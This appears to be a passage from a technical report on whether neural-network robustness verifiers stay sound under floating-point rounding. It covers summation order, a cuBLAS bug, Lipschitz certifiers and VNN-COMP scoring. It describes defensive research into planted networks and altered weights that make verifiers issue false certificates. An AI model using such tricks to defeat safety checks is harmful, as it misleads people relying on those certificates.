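| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The bounds in both rows contain the exact value, so both analyses are theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the ones first and the deployed program adds from left to right, the verifier finds 2⁵³ + 2 as the only possible value, while the program returns 2⁵³. If the property is that the sum exceeds 2⁵³, the verifier correctly proves it for the theoretical network but the program violates it, which this report calls an execution mistake without a model error.

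### When the bounds cover the deployed network

Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, the methods that currently provide provable theoretical soundness. It helps to see first when interval analysis does work. It covers the deployed program if it adds in the program's order and uses the same number format. The argument follows one addition at a time:

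1. Suppose the program adds a and b, and the verifier's lower limits for them are a₁ and b₁. Then a + b is at least a₁ + b₁.
2. The verifier rounds a₁ + b₁ down to a number that the program can also store.
3. Rounding never carries a value past a number that the machine can store. So the program's rounded sum can't fall below the verifier's new lower limit.

The same argument works for upper limits and for multiplication, and ReLU involves no rounding. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the final bounds contain the program's output.

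If the orders differ, the argument fails at the first step because the program and the verifier add different pairs of numbers, as in the sum of three numbers above.

The argument can also fail if the verifier uses a more precise format than the program. In the first section's example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a single-precision program returns 0, but a double-precision verifier gets bounds of exactly 1. The third step fails because the verifier's limits can be numbers that the program can't store. A single-precision verifier's bounds do hold for a double-precision program that uses the same order of operations, because every single-precision number is also a double-precision number.

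More precision in the verifier therefore doesn't solve the problem. It moves the bounds closer to the exact output, but practical soundness requires the bounds to contain the rounded outputs. Even a verifier with exact arithmetic, like the exact solvers in the previous section, would return only 2⁵³ + 2 for the sum of three numbers and miss the result of the program that returns 2⁵³.

Linear relaxations such as CROWN also depart from the program's order of operations because they merge layers, and Jia and Rinard exploited this difference. For example, the constants in x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ cancel to leave x, but the single-precision program returns 0 when x is 1.

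Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. A verifier can't try every order of addition because there are too many. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition never changes the result, so there are only three different ways to add three numbers, but there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the count has more than 2,000 digits.

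### Ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on MNIST networks they had built to behave differently in different computing environments. The networks classified 98.11% of images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so the 0.11% reflects deliberate misclassification. None of the ten verifier configurations was practically sound.

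These failures are more severe than the ones Jia and Rinard found by adjusting images until a verifier could barely prove the network robust on them. Here the network can misclassify the original image itself. Claiming robustness for a slightly smaller region than the verifier checked would not help, because even a region containing only the original image would fail.

However, anyone who measured accuracy in the deployment environment would notice a drop to 0.11%. Szász and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered weights are obvious to anyone who inspects them, and describe their motive as theoretical. An attacker trying to avoid detection would need a less conspicuous network, perhaps one that fails only on a few chosen inputs.

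### How much this matters for ordinary networks

One counterexample is enough to show that a verifier is unsound, even if someone built the network to produce it. But such networks can't show how often an ordinary certificate is false. As the next section explains, Murray looked for false certificates in three normally trained networks, using test images at standard distances, and found none because the rounding was too small.

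Inputs near the boundary between two classes are more vulnerable. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied networks that classify items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. They trained 100 ten-layer networks and tested them on 500 items. The software for these networks does not fix the order of summation by default.

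On unaltered items, the networks got an average of 405 right with a fixed summation order, and 402 with the worst orders the researchers could find. On items that an attack had pushed towards the boundary, the average fell from 316 to 298 at one attack strength, but the order made no difference at several others. The researchers assumed that the hardware could sum in any order, so the worst-order figures may overstate the danger.

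Shanmugavelu and colleagues also showed that another program can influence the order. They ran matrix multiplications on the same graphics processor and searched for a matrix size that made the network change its answer. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. Where the worst orders reduced the average from 316 to 298, this attack reduced it to 303. On a shared cloud machine, the environment may therefore include what other customers are running.

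Repeated testing is a poor way to rule out misclassifications caused by the order of addition. In one experiment with a classifier that computes a single sum, 1,000 real runs produced less than a third of the variation that the researchers produced by changing the order themselves. Some misclassifications appeared only about once in a thousand identical runs. But inputs far enough from the decision boundary kept their class in every order the researchers tried.

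### Fixing the environment

Szász and colleagues propose deploying the network in a deterministic environment, with a fixed number format and summation order, and having the verifier use the same format and order. Interval analysis would then cover the deployed program, by the argument above. The certificate would apply only to that environment, so moving the network to a different chip could require a new proof. Szász and colleagues did not offer a practically sound verifier.

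Some newer methods still do not cover the deployed network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) presents certificates for networks that process texts of any length, and states that they apply to the network in real arithmetic. One test network uses Mamba, a design for language models that carries a memory forward and multiplies it by a decay factor at each step. In single precision, 11% of the factors in the first layer become exactly 1, so the corresponding memories stop fading. The paper says that a certificate for the deployed network would have to treat this rounding as an extra disturbance.

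*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines how practical it is to keep the summation order fixed in kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel adds numbers first within each thread, then between threads in a group, and then between groups. Software usually sets the number of threads and the division of work for speed, and these settings also determine the summation order.

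Yang and colleagues changed Triton, a compiler for such kernels, so that it always adds in a balanced tree, starting with neighbouring pairs, then adding pairs of those results, and so on. Of 27 kernels on two NVIDIA processors, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose any order. On the newer processor, the kernel that slowed down most ran at 57% of its speed without the fixed order.

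They also built a checker that tries to prove that two compiled kernels always return identical results. In tests on 51,152 configurations, every pair it marked as equivalent returned identical results. Like the verifiers in this field, it can fail to prove true statements. It divided 2,720 versions of one attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although tests could distinguish only 266.

The checker's guarantee covers the program only down to assembly code, its last readable form. NVIDIA's software then translates that code into machine code and may reorder additions that it classifies as safe to move. A driver update could therefore change the result even if the kernel stays the same.

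A verifier would also need to account for what happens inside a single hardware instruction. The units that multiply matrices can add several products before rounding, and their makers don't fully document how. *Hawkeye* (2026) works this out from experiments. For a group of 16 products, it tests every subset by choosing numbers that make the subset add up to zero. If the subset then doesn't change even the last bit of the final result, the hardware must have added the subset's members together before adding anything else. Comparing large and small subsets of this kind reveals the order of the additions.

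*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips from different makers can give different results even when they perform operations in the same order, because they round intermediate values differently in low-precision formats. A specification of the environment therefore has to include more than a number format and an order of operations.

### A library that left out eight numbers

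An environment can also contain bugs. Yang and colleagues used experiments to reconstruct the arithmetic of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix multiplication. In one set of tests, their version matched cuBLAS exactly for 110,753 of 110,813 matrix sizes, and the other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS.

It is easiest to see with two matrices filled with ones, where every entry of the result is a sum of 8,648 ones. The answer should be 8,648, but the library returns 8,640:

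1. The library adds in steps of 64 numbers. There are 135 full steps, which leaves 8 numbers over.
2. It divides the work among nine groups of threads. Since 135 divides evenly by nine, each group gets 15 full steps.
3. No group gets the last 8 numbers, so the library leaves them out of the sum.

Single precision can store 8,648 exactly, so the discrepancy isn't a rounding error. A verifier that perfectly modelled the intended order of additions and number format would still give bounds of exactly 8,648. The bug affects few matrix sizes, and PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never uses the faulty routine. But the bug shows that proving facts about rounding is not enough, because the proof also assumes that the program adds all the numbers.

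### Covering every order at once

A verifier doesn't have to follow one order if it can bound the error for all of them. Murray's certifier, developed after Szász and colleagues' paper, takes this approach. If a layer adds n products of weights and inputs, then in any order

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error from rounding one result, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double.

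The plain sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 involves only two rounded additions, so the factor is (1 + u)² − 1. Multiplying this by 2⁵³ + 2 gives an error bound of barely more than 2. The resulting range, from about 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, contains the results of both machines, whichever order the verifier uses.

Murray carries such bounds through the layers and requires the winning class's lead to exceed their total. This makes the certifier practically sound for environments that round every operation separately in the standard way. The computer-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, and the extension to other orders relies on a textbook result.

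In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, the bound's allowance for a layer that reads the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture is about 3.5 times the total size of the products, far too large to prove anything. Murray also leaves merged operations and hardware-specific kernels, which are common on graphics processors, to future work.

Szász's slides state that no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating-point execution. Murray disagrees and names several that are, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, which add allowances for rounding to their bounds. Murray and Szász may partly disagree about which environment a verifier is meant to cover. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, has separate settings for double- and single-precision networks, so a proof from the double-precision setting is not reliable for a single-precision deployment.

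The single-precision setting avoids that mismatch but proves very little for most of the networks Murray tested. Its verified robust accuracy was 90.46% for the MNIST network and at most 0.02% for the other four.

Rhyner and colleagues instead make the order of addition irrelevant. They work with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is one of 15 values between −6 and 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 other numbers. If all these powers equal 1, every product is a multiple of 0.25 and none is larger than 36, or 144 such units. Single precision can store every whole number of units up to 2²⁴, so it can add about 116,000 products in any order without rounding.

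Real layers mix different powers of two, which makes the common unit smaller and uses up this capacity faster. While training a language model with 8 billion parameters, Rhyner and colleagues found that at least 99.2% of matrix multiplication results still fitted. Their system, CertiSum, checks whether a result is certain to be exact and recalculates it exactly if not. Over 200 training steps, it produced identical values on AMD and NVIDIA processors. For the larger input sizes they tested, CertiSum made each step 12% to 61% slower than ordinary MXFP4 training.

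CertiSum is a training system and does not prove anything about robustness. But if a network ran this way, a verifier would have one well-defined result for each sum, on either maker's hardware. The verifier would still have to model the rounding to 4 bits between layers, which introduces much larger errors than changing the order of summation does.

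## A formally verified certifier that issued false certificates

Murray's bound on rounding, which covers every order of addition at once, repairs an earlier robustness certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built that certifier and proved its code correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Murray later found that it issues certificates that are false for networks running in single precision. The proof is correct, but it applies to a network that computes in exact arithmetic.

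### The Lipschitz check

Tobler and colleagues' certifier relies on a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number that limits how fast one class's lead over another can change as the input moves. If the input moves by a distance ε, the lead changes by at most Lε. So the predicted class can't change if

lead at x > L × ε

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rather than the largest change to any pixel.

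For an example, take the network from the section on image classifiers and let its output be the score of class A:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Class B always scores 1. To find L, multiply together the most that each step can magnify a difference between two inputs:

1. The first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). This makes every difference √2 times as long.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is 1.
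3. Adding the two results magnifies a difference by at most √2.

This gives L = √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, class A scores 2 and leads by 1. The check succeeds for ε = 0.4, where Lε is 0.8, and fails for ε = 0.6, where Lε is 1.2. A counterexample does exist for ε = 0.6, because at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0 class A scores only 0.8.

L is exact in this small network, but in a deep one the product is often far too large because it combines the worst case for every layer, as do the matrix bounds in the section on small transformers. A failed check therefore usually leaves it unknown whether the property holds.

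*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) made the method practical by training networks to keep L small. These networks have an extra class that scores highest whenever the check fails. Since this class is never the right answer, training pushes the network towards leads that are large compared with Lε. The same L applies to every input, so the certifier computes it once and then needs only a few multiplications and comparisons per image.

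A large lead proves little without a limit on L. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show an ordinary image network whose lead on one CIFAR-10 picture falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small L had a certificate for a distance of about 0.24 around the same picture. They also note that standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer with certificates for distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

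### Why L must not be too small

The certifier misses some robust images if L is too large and issues false certificates if L is too small. With L = 1.5 in the example, Lε would be 0.9 at ε = 0.6, and the check would succeed despite the counterexample.

Leino and colleagues computed each layer's largest stretch with the *power method*. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly turns it towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and measures how much the layer stretches it. The layer can't stretch any vector by more than the maximum, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

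Tobler and colleagues used *Gram iteration* instead, a method from Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*. It starts from the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the largest stretch. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the largest stretch, so the method can do this, measure again and take a square root to get a tighter limit. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the true answer is 2:

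| Rounds | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods get close quickly, but only Gram iteration is safe to stop at any point.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in Leino and colleagues' program that an attacker could exploit:

- **A bug in computing L.** The program adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. When a network has very small weights, this constant makes L too small. Tobler and colleagues rescaled a non-robust MNIST network in a way that left its behaviour essentially unchanged, and the program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.
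- **A bug in the check.** If all classes had the same score, the program certified the result at any distance, although a tie is the least robust result possible.
- **Rounding.** For a network with extremely small weights, L came out as 0, and the program certified everything.

### What Tobler and colleagues proved

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each piece of code must guarantee and a tool checks the proof that it does. The main guarantee is that if the certifier accepts a list of scores for a distance ε, then every input that produces exactly those scores keeps its class under any change of up to ε. The proof also covers the code that computes L. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, including the two that Gram iteration depends on.

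The certifier computes with fractions, so its own arithmetic has no uncontrolled rounding. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) demonstrates attacks that exploit a certifier's rounding even on linear models, where an exact formula gives the distance to the decision boundary.

Safe bounds on L only slightly reduce the number of certificates. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the test images at a distance of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than Leino and colleagues' program. Calculating with fractions was slow, though, and computing L for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

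Tobler and colleagues warned that their proof models the network in real arithmetic. Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, so the slack could have absorbed the network's rounding errors in practice.

### How large the problem is in ordinary networks

Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' three networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The first search looked for false certificates anywhere, not just at test images:

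1. Start from a test image and use an attack to find a nearby input in another class.
2. Narrow the gap between the two until one point has a certificate that reaches the other, although the deployed network puts them in different classes.
3. Move the first point away to make the distance as large as possible.
4. Recheck the pair using exact fractions.

Murray collected 30 such pairs for each network in single precision, and as many again in half and double precision. So the slack doesn't always make up for the rounding. But in single precision the distances were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit picture is about 0.004, or 2,000 times the largest of these distances. Two different 8-bit pictures can't be that close together, so these failures can't affect a system that accepts only such pictures.

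The second search was closer to normal use. Murray ran an attack from each certified test image, staying within the standard distance and allowing only 8-bit images. The attack found no false certificates on the three ordinary networks.

Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew while the functions they compute in exact arithmetic barely changed. The same attack now succeeded:

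| Network | Distance | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 of 9,549 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 |

These are minimum counts, since an attack can miss counterexamples. The altered MNIST network kept nearly as many certificates as the original, which had 9,574, so a customer could hardly have told from the certified rate that something was wrong. As with the planted networks in the previous two sections, this attack requires control over the weights.

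The false certificates are consistent with Tobler and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the certifier receives exact scores. A deployed network supplies rounded scores, and it also rounds when it processes the changed image.

### Why a larger L does not help

A slightly larger Lipschitz constant L would not leave enough room for rounding, because L limits how much the output changes in proportion to the distance moved, and rounding makes the output jump.

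A program that computes x + 1 in single precision can only return values 2⁻²³ apart just above 1. If x = 2⁻²⁴, the exact answer lies halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, and the program returns 1. For the next larger x it can store, only 2⁻⁴⁷ away, it returns 1 + 2⁻²³. The output changes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input, whereas in exact arithmetic the ratio is always 1.

With real-number inputs, no finite L covers such a jump. A machine can represent only finitely many inputs, so some enormous L would work, but the distances it certified would be too small to be useful. With L at 17 million, a lead of 1 would certify a distance of only 6 × 10⁻⁸.

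This also explains why the false certificates in ordinary networks appear at tiny distances. As ε shrinks, Lε shrinks with it, but the rounding error does not. When ε is small enough, a lead smaller than the rounding error can pass the check.

### The repair

Murray therefore keeps the L of the theoretical network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The allowance has to hold for every input within the distance ε, and the certifier works it out layer by layer:

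1. **Limit the size of the values.** The input is at most as long as the original image plus ε. Each layer can multiply that length by its largest stretch and then add the length of its constants.
2. **Rule out overflow.** Single precision can't store numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the error bounds don't apply beyond that. The certifier checks that no product or sum in the layer can get that large, even with the rounding error from earlier layers.
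3. **Limit the departure from exact arithmetic.** If D is the limit for the previous layer, the new limit is αD + β. Here α is slightly more than the layer's largest stretch, and β covers the layer's own rounding, which grows with the size of the values.

The recursion has the same form as the crosscoder bound in the section on small transformers, where the errors grew too fast for a useful result. Here each layer adds only a tiny error, and training has kept the stretches small.

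The final check subtracts two allowances:

computed lead at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Both allowances are needed because L is valid only for the theoretical network. The exact lead at x may be up to E₁ smaller than the deployed network's lead there. The exact lead at the changed image may be up to Lε smaller than the exact lead at x, and the deployed network's lead at the changed image may be up to E₂ smaller still. In the earlier example, with a lead of 1 and Lε = 0.8, the certificate would still hold if E₁ and E₂ added up to less than 0.2.

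These worst-case allowances can be much larger than the real errors. Before deployment, a developer can reduce them by also running the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs, plus a small proved limit on the double-precision run's error, bounds the rounding error at x. The double-precision run also shows how large the values at x are, which gives tighter limits for the region around x.

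Murray also sped up the calculation of L by running Gram iteration in double precision and adding a margin proved to cover the rounding error. The calculation now takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Certificates lost to the repair

The repaired certifier rejects every known false certificate. On the altered networks, it certifies nothing at the standard distances, so it also withholds any certificates that would be true.

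The table shows the percentage of test cases certified for ordinary single-precision networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

| Network | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case allowances | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
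| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS, widest network | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

A lost certificate may still be correct, so the table gives only an upper limit on how many of the original certificates could be false. For MNIST, the repaired certifier confirms all but 9 of the 9,574. For CIFAR-10, it leaves about 1,300 of 4,612 unconfirmed, although Murray's attack found no counterexample to any of them.

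The CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2 percentage points under the worst-case allowances, mainly because its inputs are large relative to the distance certified. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 points. A typical CIFAR-10 image, measured as a vector, is 207 times as long as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Larger inputs produce more rounding error, and a small ε leaves little room for it. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than Lε.

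Width also has some effect on the loss. When Murray widened the layers of the HIGGS network from 128 units to 1,024, the loss under worst-case allowances rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points. Using measurements instead kept it to 1.4 points or less.

The number format matters more. The repair loses no certificates in double precision, but in half precision the certifier certifies nothing, so the method currently cannot help developers who use short formats.

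### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a set of verification tools from ETH Zurich that includes GPUPoly. Murray knows of no other public verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding and works on networks of this size. GPUPoly's own single-precision setting proved almost nothing for most of these networks, so Murray also tested a modified version, which analyses the network in double precision but allows for single-precision rounding in its multiplications. The modified version doesn't fully allow for rounding in additions, so the comparison favours ERAN.

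The table gives verified robust accuracy in percent. Murray's figures include the double-precision measurements.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
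| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN does better in exact arithmetic but loses over 90% of its verified accuracy once it allows for rounding. Murray attributes such losses to ERAN adding a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, because these allowances compound through the network's depth and width. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final lead. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

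ERAN and Murray's certifier don't prove quite the same thing. ERAN limits the change to each pixel, and Murray chose those limits so that ERAN's region fits inside the certifier's, which gives ERAN the easier task. But Leino and colleagues' training method produced all of these networks and is designed to keep L small, so the results don't show that Murray's certifier would beat ERAN on networks trained in other ways. Leino and colleagues note that L is usually too large to be useful on typical networks.

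### What users still have to trust

Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, but a certificate still depends on several assumptions that the proof doesn't establish:

- **Axioms.** The proof assumes ten basic facts about the largest stretch of a matrix, such as that it never exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also uses six standard axioms from Rocq's library. The matrix facts are textbook results, so this is probably the least worrying assumption.
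- **The model of arithmetic.** The proof assumes that the machine rounds each operation to the nearest number it can store, including numbers very close to zero. TensorFlow, a common framework for running networks, violates this in single and double precision. It replaces results smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ in single precision with zero, and offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray ran the networks with separate code that follows the assumed rules. An appendix extends the error bounds to TensorFlow's behaviour at almost no cost in tightness, but Rocq has not checked that extension. Merged operations and specialised hardware remain outside the theory.
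- **The certifier's code.** The certifier consists of about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof shows that this code implements the theory correctly. Its calculations for the theoretical network exactly match those of Tobler and colleagues' verified program on the three image networks, and Murray audited the new parts by hand.

Tobler and colleagues therefore verified a program that ignores rounding in the network. Murray verified a theory that accounts for this rounding, but did not verify the program that applies the theory. Two of the three flaws in Leino and colleagues' certifier were coding mistakes, which checking the theory alone would not have prevented.

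## How verdicts are checked: replayed counterexamples and machine-checked proofs

A mature verifier is a large program, and proving all of its code correct is close to infeasible. The alternative is to check each answer it gives, which is harder for some answers than for others.

A "violated" answer comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. The run also tests the program that computes the network. If the deployed program breaks the property on that input, the violation is real even if the verifier had bugs or rounding errors.

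A "holds" answer covers too many inputs to test one by one. For a CIFAR-10 picture with changes of up to 2/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to five levels, which allows up to 5³⁰⁷² different 8-bit pictures. To check the answer, a second program therefore needs a proof it can follow step by step.

### Counterexamples that worked on only one machine

The VNN-COMP contest relies on this difference because its organisers usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the tool that answered "violated" has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, every tool that answered "holds" loses 150 points. A "holds" answer that nobody refutes counts as correct.

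In 2025 the organisers found a problem with this check. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. The organisers hadn't noticed this in earlier contests. They published two sets of results, one that accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they ran it, and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. These are the wrong answers in the main track:

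| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The more lenient rule produces eight times as many errors because it is lenient only towards tools that answer "violated". Each extra counterexample it accepts turns other tools' "holds" answers into errors. The published totals fit this explanation, since each tool's count of correct "holds" answers falls by exactly as much as its errors rise. But no tool's count of correct "violated" answers changes, so the totals don't show which tools supplied the extra counterexamples.

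SobolBox accounts for most of the errors under either rule. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. It doesn't try to prove these results, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

### How two contradictory answers can both be right

A tolerance changes the question. The toy network from the first section shows how:

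y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

In the example, y is at most 1 whenever a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one tool proves this property, and another submits a = 1.000001, b = 0 as a counterexample. The output is 1.000001, which is above 1, but the input lies just outside the region. With a tolerance of 0.000001 on the inputs, the organisers would have to accept the counterexample, although the first tool's proof is also correct. The counterexample shows only that the property fails on a slightly larger region.

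Ladner and colleagues describe the rules that the organisers adopted in 2026 to prevent this. They run every counterexample in a reference environment, version 1.26.0 of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, and ignore any output that the tool itself reports. There are three possible results:

| Result of the check | Points for the tool | Effect on tools that answered "holds" |
|---|---|---|
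| Input inside the region, output breaks the property exactly | 10 | −150 |
| Input inside the region, output breaks the property only if allowed an error of 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Anything else | −150 | None |

The middle row exists because a genuine counterexample close to the boundary may give a slightly different output in ONNX Runtime than in the verifier, and it would be unfair to penalise the tool for that. But this means contradictory answers can still both earn full points. In the toy example, a = 1, b = 0 gives exactly 1, which isn't a violation but is within 0.0001 of one. A tool that submitted it would get 10 points, and so would the tool with the proof. The new rule only stops other tools from losing points because of a near miss.

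The effect of a fixed tolerance of 0.0001 also depends on the scale of a network's outputs. If all of a classifier's scores are smaller than 0.00005 in magnitude, no two of them differ by 0.0001, so any input in the region would count as a near miss for a local robustness property.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the reference environment. ONNX Runtime rounds too, so a tool could correctly prove a property of the theoretical network and still lose 150 points because that rounding pushes one input across the boundary. The processor also varies, because the organisers use the one in whichever machine the tool's developers chose. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but a counterexample that passes the check may still fail on a product's own hardware. Kaulen and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples that work on many machines.

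### Results in 2026

The main track had 24 sets of questions, each worth up to 100 points. The last column includes "violated" answers for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
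| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won the smaller extended track, with the maximum of 600 points.

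The number of incorrect answers is a poor measure of how reliable a tool's proofs are. Agate, an early version of a tool by one developer, had 955 incorrect answers, but a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, so it may have found genuine ones. NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers affected the ranking more. Of these, 86 came from one set of questions about sentence classifiers, where NeuralSAT scored below zero despite 963 correct answers. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

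A zero in the last column doesn't establish soundness either, because the organisers can't check a "holds" answer that nobody refutes. SobolBox got credit for 204 such answers without proving any of them. ACT's unrefuted answers about the vision transformers earned it the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN got 61.5. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case from 2023, when the verifier Marabou answered "holds" to every question about a set of vision transformers and no tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound, though ACT's may still be correct.

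### Questions with known answers

An obvious way to check a verifier is to test it on problems whose answers are already known. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to do this, training networks to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it finds a counterexample, the proof method never runs. If the attack misses the counterexample, the verifier has to run its proof method, which is the part that might be unsound.

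The networks are small and classify random points into two classes. Zhou and colleagues made them like this:

1. **Choose where to hide the counterexample.** For half of the points, they picked a location near a corner of the permitted region. With 75 inputs, the region has 2⁷⁵ corners, so an attack is unlikely to try the right one.
2. **Train the network to get that location wrong, but only just.** When the wrong class won by a large margin, attacks found the counterexample more easily.
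3. **Train the network to get the rest of the region right.** They repeatedly attacked the network and trained it on the results. Each new round tended to undo earlier ones, so they kept training on the results of the last 300 rounds.
4. **Discard the easy ones.** They removed every counterexample that much stronger attacks could find.

Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 passed the last step. In the two networks examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly. Half of the questions have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every "holds" verdict is wrong.

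Zhou and colleagues then tested four well-known verifiers and found wrong "holds" answers from three:

| Verifier | Type of network | Wrong "holds" answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh units | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

The first two rows show results for verifiers splitting on units. When they split the input region instead, they made seven and four errors. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

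The errors on average pooling came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and not from rounding. An average pooling layer slides a small window across the picture and outputs the average at each position. The window may move by less than its own width, so neighbouring positions overlap. auto_LiRPA was written as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so for layers where it didn't, the library produced bounds for the wrong calculation without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

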